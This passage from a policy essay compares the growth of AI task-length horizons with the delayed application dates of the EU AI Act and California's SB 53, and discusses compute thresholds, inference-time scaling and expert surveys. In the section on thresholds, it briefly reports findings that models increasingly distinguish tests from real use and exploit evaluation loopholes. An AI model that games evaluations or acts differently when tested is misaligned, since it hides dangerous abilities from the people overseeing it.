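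A single rate also fits the past badly because progress has sped up. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) put the horizon's doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in the first part of 2025. Applying those rates to 2024 and 2025, and METR's latest rate to 2026, gives about 70-fold growth between June 2024, when the EU signed the AI Act, and September 2026. A constant doubling time of 3.6 months would give 180-fold growth over the same period, and seven months would give 14-fold.

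### From GPT-4o to GPT-6 Astra

On 13 June 2024, the day of the signing, the best public model on Epoch's index was OpenAI's GPT-4o, with a score of 128.8. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives a score of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released about 27 months after the signing. The 37-point difference is almost twice the gap between GPT-4o and LLaMA-65B, which Meta released in February 2023. Recalibration may account for about a point of it, because Lee's score for the older GPT-5.6 Sol is slightly higher than the one Epoch listed in August. But two newer models had overtaken GPT-6 Astra by November.

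Time horizons give a more tangible but rougher comparison. METR's January figures were 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released 15 months before the signing, and one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released eight months after it. The best model in June 2024 was probably somewhere in between. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If that means 40 hours, the horizon grew between 40-fold and 690-fold. The year-by-year estimate of 70-fold is within that range, but the 14-fold growth implied by the seven-month rate is below it.

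In June 2024, a recruiter could have asked GPT-4o to write a formula for sorting a spreadsheet of applicants. A model with a horizon of a working week would have roughly even odds of building and debugging an entire screening program. Until December 2027, a company can sell that program in the EU without meeting the AI Act's high-risk requirements.

The comparison holds best for work that software can check. METR describes its tasks as self-contained, with clear criteria for success, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that software cannot score. Its horizon also refers to a 50% chance of success. A 99% horizon would matter more to an employer that wants software to reject applicants without supervision, but METR has too few suitable tasks to measure one.

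### Periods that have not ended

In early December 2026, the EU's rules for listed uses were 12 months away and those for regulated products were 20 months away. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow tenfold before the rules for listed uses apply and 47-fold before those for regulated products do. If it doubles every seven months, it will grow threefold and sevenfold over the same periods. All four estimates assume that the horizon keeps growing exponentially, which it may not.

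The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes three plausible paths for AI progress between now and 2030. Progress could slow or level off, for instance if developers run short of data or energy, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI systems speed up AI research. The report drew on more than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations, and makes no policy recommendations.

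There are arguments for both a slowdown and an acceleration. *metr time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicted that growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027 because developers can't keep increasing their spending on reinforcement learning so quickly once it takes up a large share of their computing budget. METR's November estimate showed no clear slowdown. Mowshowitz reports that METR's heavily redacted study of Anthropic found no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further.

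Recent forecasts have tended to be too low. In January 2026, Cotra gave a one-in-five chance that the longest horizon would exceed about 40 hours by the end of the year. If the report of a working-week horizon is right, the best models had reached roughly 40 hours by November.

Extrapolating the trend too far ahead produces figures that are unsuitable for planning. Providers of older high-risk systems for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply. If the horizon doubled every 3.6 months, a 40-hour horizon would grow to about 95 years of full-time work by then. Tasks that long would be far outside the range METR has tested, and Nguyen and Fithian showed that even within that range, equal multiples of the horizon are not equal gains in ability.

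### Does a long delay make a rule obsolete?

If AI improves 22-fold before a rule applies, the rule may be out of date by then, depending on what it is tied to.

The EU's rules for hiring software are defined by how the software is used, so they cover a vendor that ranks applicants with a simple statistical model from 2015 as well as one that sells an AI agent in 2028. Applicants need protection from discrimination in both cases, so the rules will still be useful when they take effect. The delay harms applicants whom employers assess in the meantime, and the exemption for systems already on the market prolongs that harm. The ban on AI-made intimate images is defined by an outcome and should last equally well, because the technique used to make the picture does not matter to the victim.

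Parts of a use-based rule can still become outdated. Human oversight is practical when a recruiter checks 20 rankings a day, but much harder when an agent exchanges thousands of messages with applicants. Technical standards become outdated faster than the duties they support, because a test written for software that produces a score may not suit software that conducts an interview. A list of uses can also omit something new, as the first draft of the AI Act did with foundation models.

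Rules tied to a technical feature become outdated faster. That feature is usually training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶. Legislators chose training compute because larger training runs had generally produced more capable models and because a developer can estimate it before training begins.

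For such a rule, the age of the threshold matters more than the delay after adoption, so a legislature gains little by shortening the delay if it copies an old threshold. SB 53 applied only three months after it was signed, but its threshold had already appeared in President Biden's executive order of October 2023. The threshold was 26 months old when the law took effect, and it will keep ageing while the law is in force.

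### Compute thresholds and inference-time scaling

Reasoning models weakened the link between training compute and ability. Bengio and colleagues describe inference-time scaling as letting a model use more computing power to work through intermediate steps before it answers. This happens when someone uses the model, so it does not count towards a training threshold. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the EU's threshold, and lets it work ten times longer on each problem. The model may solve much harder problems, but its training compute is the same, so the presumption still does not apply.

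Two models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek show how large the effect can be. DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on V3, 25 days later. Epoch AI scores V3 at 133.1 and R1 at 139.7. V3 took roughly 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train and R1 added little to that, so both were well below the EU's threshold. Yet R1 scored 11 points higher than the best public model when the AI Act was signed. Some of its advantage came from the extra training that taught it to reason, not only from longer answers. SB 53 counts such later training towards its threshold, which helps when that training is large, but it does not count the computing used to answer questions.

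Developers have also learned to get more out of small models. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, released in April 2026, uses only about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) at a time, and its training almost certainly took less than 10²⁵ operations. It scores 145, compared with GPT-4o's 128.8. A fixed threshold can also cover too many models, because as companies spend more on training, models no longer near the frontier exceed it and become subject to duties meant for the most advanced ones.

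The thresholds still have some use. Bengio and colleagues found that additional training compute still improves models, so the most capable ones are likely to remain above the thresholds. Thresholds also spare small developers from having to prove they are exempt. Their main weakness is that they may miss a dangerous model just below the frontier.

The EU can correct this more easily than California. The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, or designate a model below it that is as capable as those above it. Either government could instead tie legal duties to what a model can do, but that requires reliable tests. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release.

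In a 2024 survey of European specialists by Ojanen and colleagues, 58% of 19 respondents agreed that the EU should proactively regulate AI infrastructure, computing power and chips, and 21% disagreed. But Ojanen and colleagues warn that such rules could quickly become obsolete if models become more efficient.

### Capability, harm and adoption

Critics can object that the comparison measures capability rather than harm. Being able to finish a week-long programming task does not by itself make a model harmful, and 22-fold growth in the horizon does not mean 22 times as much harm. For hiring software, capability may be nearly irrelevant, because the harm depends on how many employers use the software and how biased it is, so an old, weak program can be worse than a new one.

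The objection is less convincing for frontier safety rules, because some dangers become possible only when models reach a certain level of capability. In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues also describe growing evidence that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in cyberattacks, but they note that there is little systematic data on how common or severe many AI harms are. Nobody can yet convert doublings into expected damage. Counting doublings is therefore useful as a warning about delays to rules on advanced models, but it doesn't tell us much about what people lose when the EU postpones its hiring rules.

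Companies also adopt AI more slowly than developers improve it. When Naam compared the same models at 80% reliability, the time horizons projected from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as those on real work inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those inside Google. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if the gap stayed constant, time horizons on real work would reach each level about 18 months after the benchmark projections at the current rate. That would give legislators more time, but progress at work would be just as fast once it began. Naam finds that the gap is widening, which would give them even more time.

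AI adoption can be slower than AI progress and still be fast by other standards. By February 2026, at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week, and Bengio and colleagues judge that AI has spread faster than the personal computer did. In some countries over half the population used AI, but across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share was probably under 10%. Delaying a rule during rapid adoption creates a further problem, because employers and customers come to depend on products that were designed without the rule in mind. One respondent to the survey by Ojanen and colleagues feared that the market would settle into an unsafe state in which intervening is even harder.

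### Laws that already apply

Other laws still apply while an AI rule is postponed. An employer that rejects women because of their sex breaks European discrimination law whether or not it uses AI, and data protection law covers the personal information in their applications. Ojanen and colleagues asked which EU digital laws matter most for putting the AI Act into effect. The Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, came first, with 74% of respondents calling it somewhat or very important, compared with 63% for the General Data Protection Regulation.

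These laws mostly help after something has gone wrong, and a rejected applicant may not know that an employer used software, let alone that it made a mistake. The high-risk rules would require the vendor to look for such mistakes before selling the product. Existing law also protects people only if someone enforces it. Several respondents criticised weak enforcement of the GDPR, and Ojanen and colleagues cite the lack of action over ChatGPT's failure to comply with it. The argument that older laws are enough is therefore stronger in countries with active regulators and for harms that victims can see.

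### Do companies prepare early?

A long legal delay does less damage if companies comply before they have to, and there is some evidence that they do. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025, before SB 53 made such frameworks compulsory for large developers.

Many developers were less forthcoming about their training data than about their safety frameworks in the year before the Commission could fine them. The exemption for older models may explain part of the difference. The rest is probably because a developer writes its own safety framework and can use it to reassure customers, whereas a summary of training data may help copyright owners to sue. If so, companies are most likely to comply early with the duties they mind least.

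There is little direct public evidence on whether companies stop preparing after a postponement. Law firms advised clients to keep working on the EU's high-risk rules, but that doesn't show whether the clients did. Companies clearly have an incentive to wait, since those in Colorado that had put off their impact assessments never had to do them. A researcher could test the effect of a postponement by comparing compliance spending at makers of hiring software, whose deadline moved by 16 months, with spending at makers of chatbots, whose deadline did not move.

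### What experts expect

Bengio and colleagues call the timing problem an "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve rapidly, but evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Governments may lock in ineffective measures if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data. This resembles the Collingridge dilemma, except that a new version of the technology may appear before researchers have finished studying the last one.

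Their own figures show how quickly the evidence goes out of date. In February 2026, they wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. "Reliably" is a stricter test than a 50% chance of success, so this figure is not comparable with GPT-6 Astra's figure of a working week. Even so, the length of task at least tripled in a year, and the EU's rules for listed uses are still about a year from applying.

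Ojanen and colleagues asked specialists whether governments would keep up. They used a Policy Delphi, a survey in several anonymous rounds designed to map disagreement rather than build consensus. They invited 203 people in April 2024. Of these, 22 answered the first questionnaire, 19 answered the second, and 12 answered both. Participants rated statements on five-point scales and could explain their answers.

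In the first round, 81% of respondents thought it likely or very likely that AI would develop too fast over the next ten years for governments to keep up, "resulting in regulatory gaps", and 86% thought this undesirable. Only 9% thought it likely that safety concerns would lead to severe restrictions on larger and more capable models within a few years. Respondents were divided on whether the AI Act's risk-based approach would suit increasingly capable general-purpose systems, with 34% considering it likely, 24% unlikely and the rest neutral.

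The 81% reflects the opinions of about 20 Europeans, most of them from universities, think tanks and EU institutions. The statement also combined two claims, that AI would outpace governments and that gaps would result, so someone who accepted only the first had no clear way to answer. One participant rejected the premise and argued that new technologies must adapt to the values set out in regulation, not the other way round.

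Only 18 people answered the second-round question about what would keep the AI Act effective as the technology changes. Of these, 84% rated enforcement resources somewhat or very important, and 78% said the same of the power to update the law through implementing and delegated acts, a difference of one person. A smaller share, 61%, gave that rating to a technology-neutral definition of AI, which is meant to keep a law from becoming outdated.
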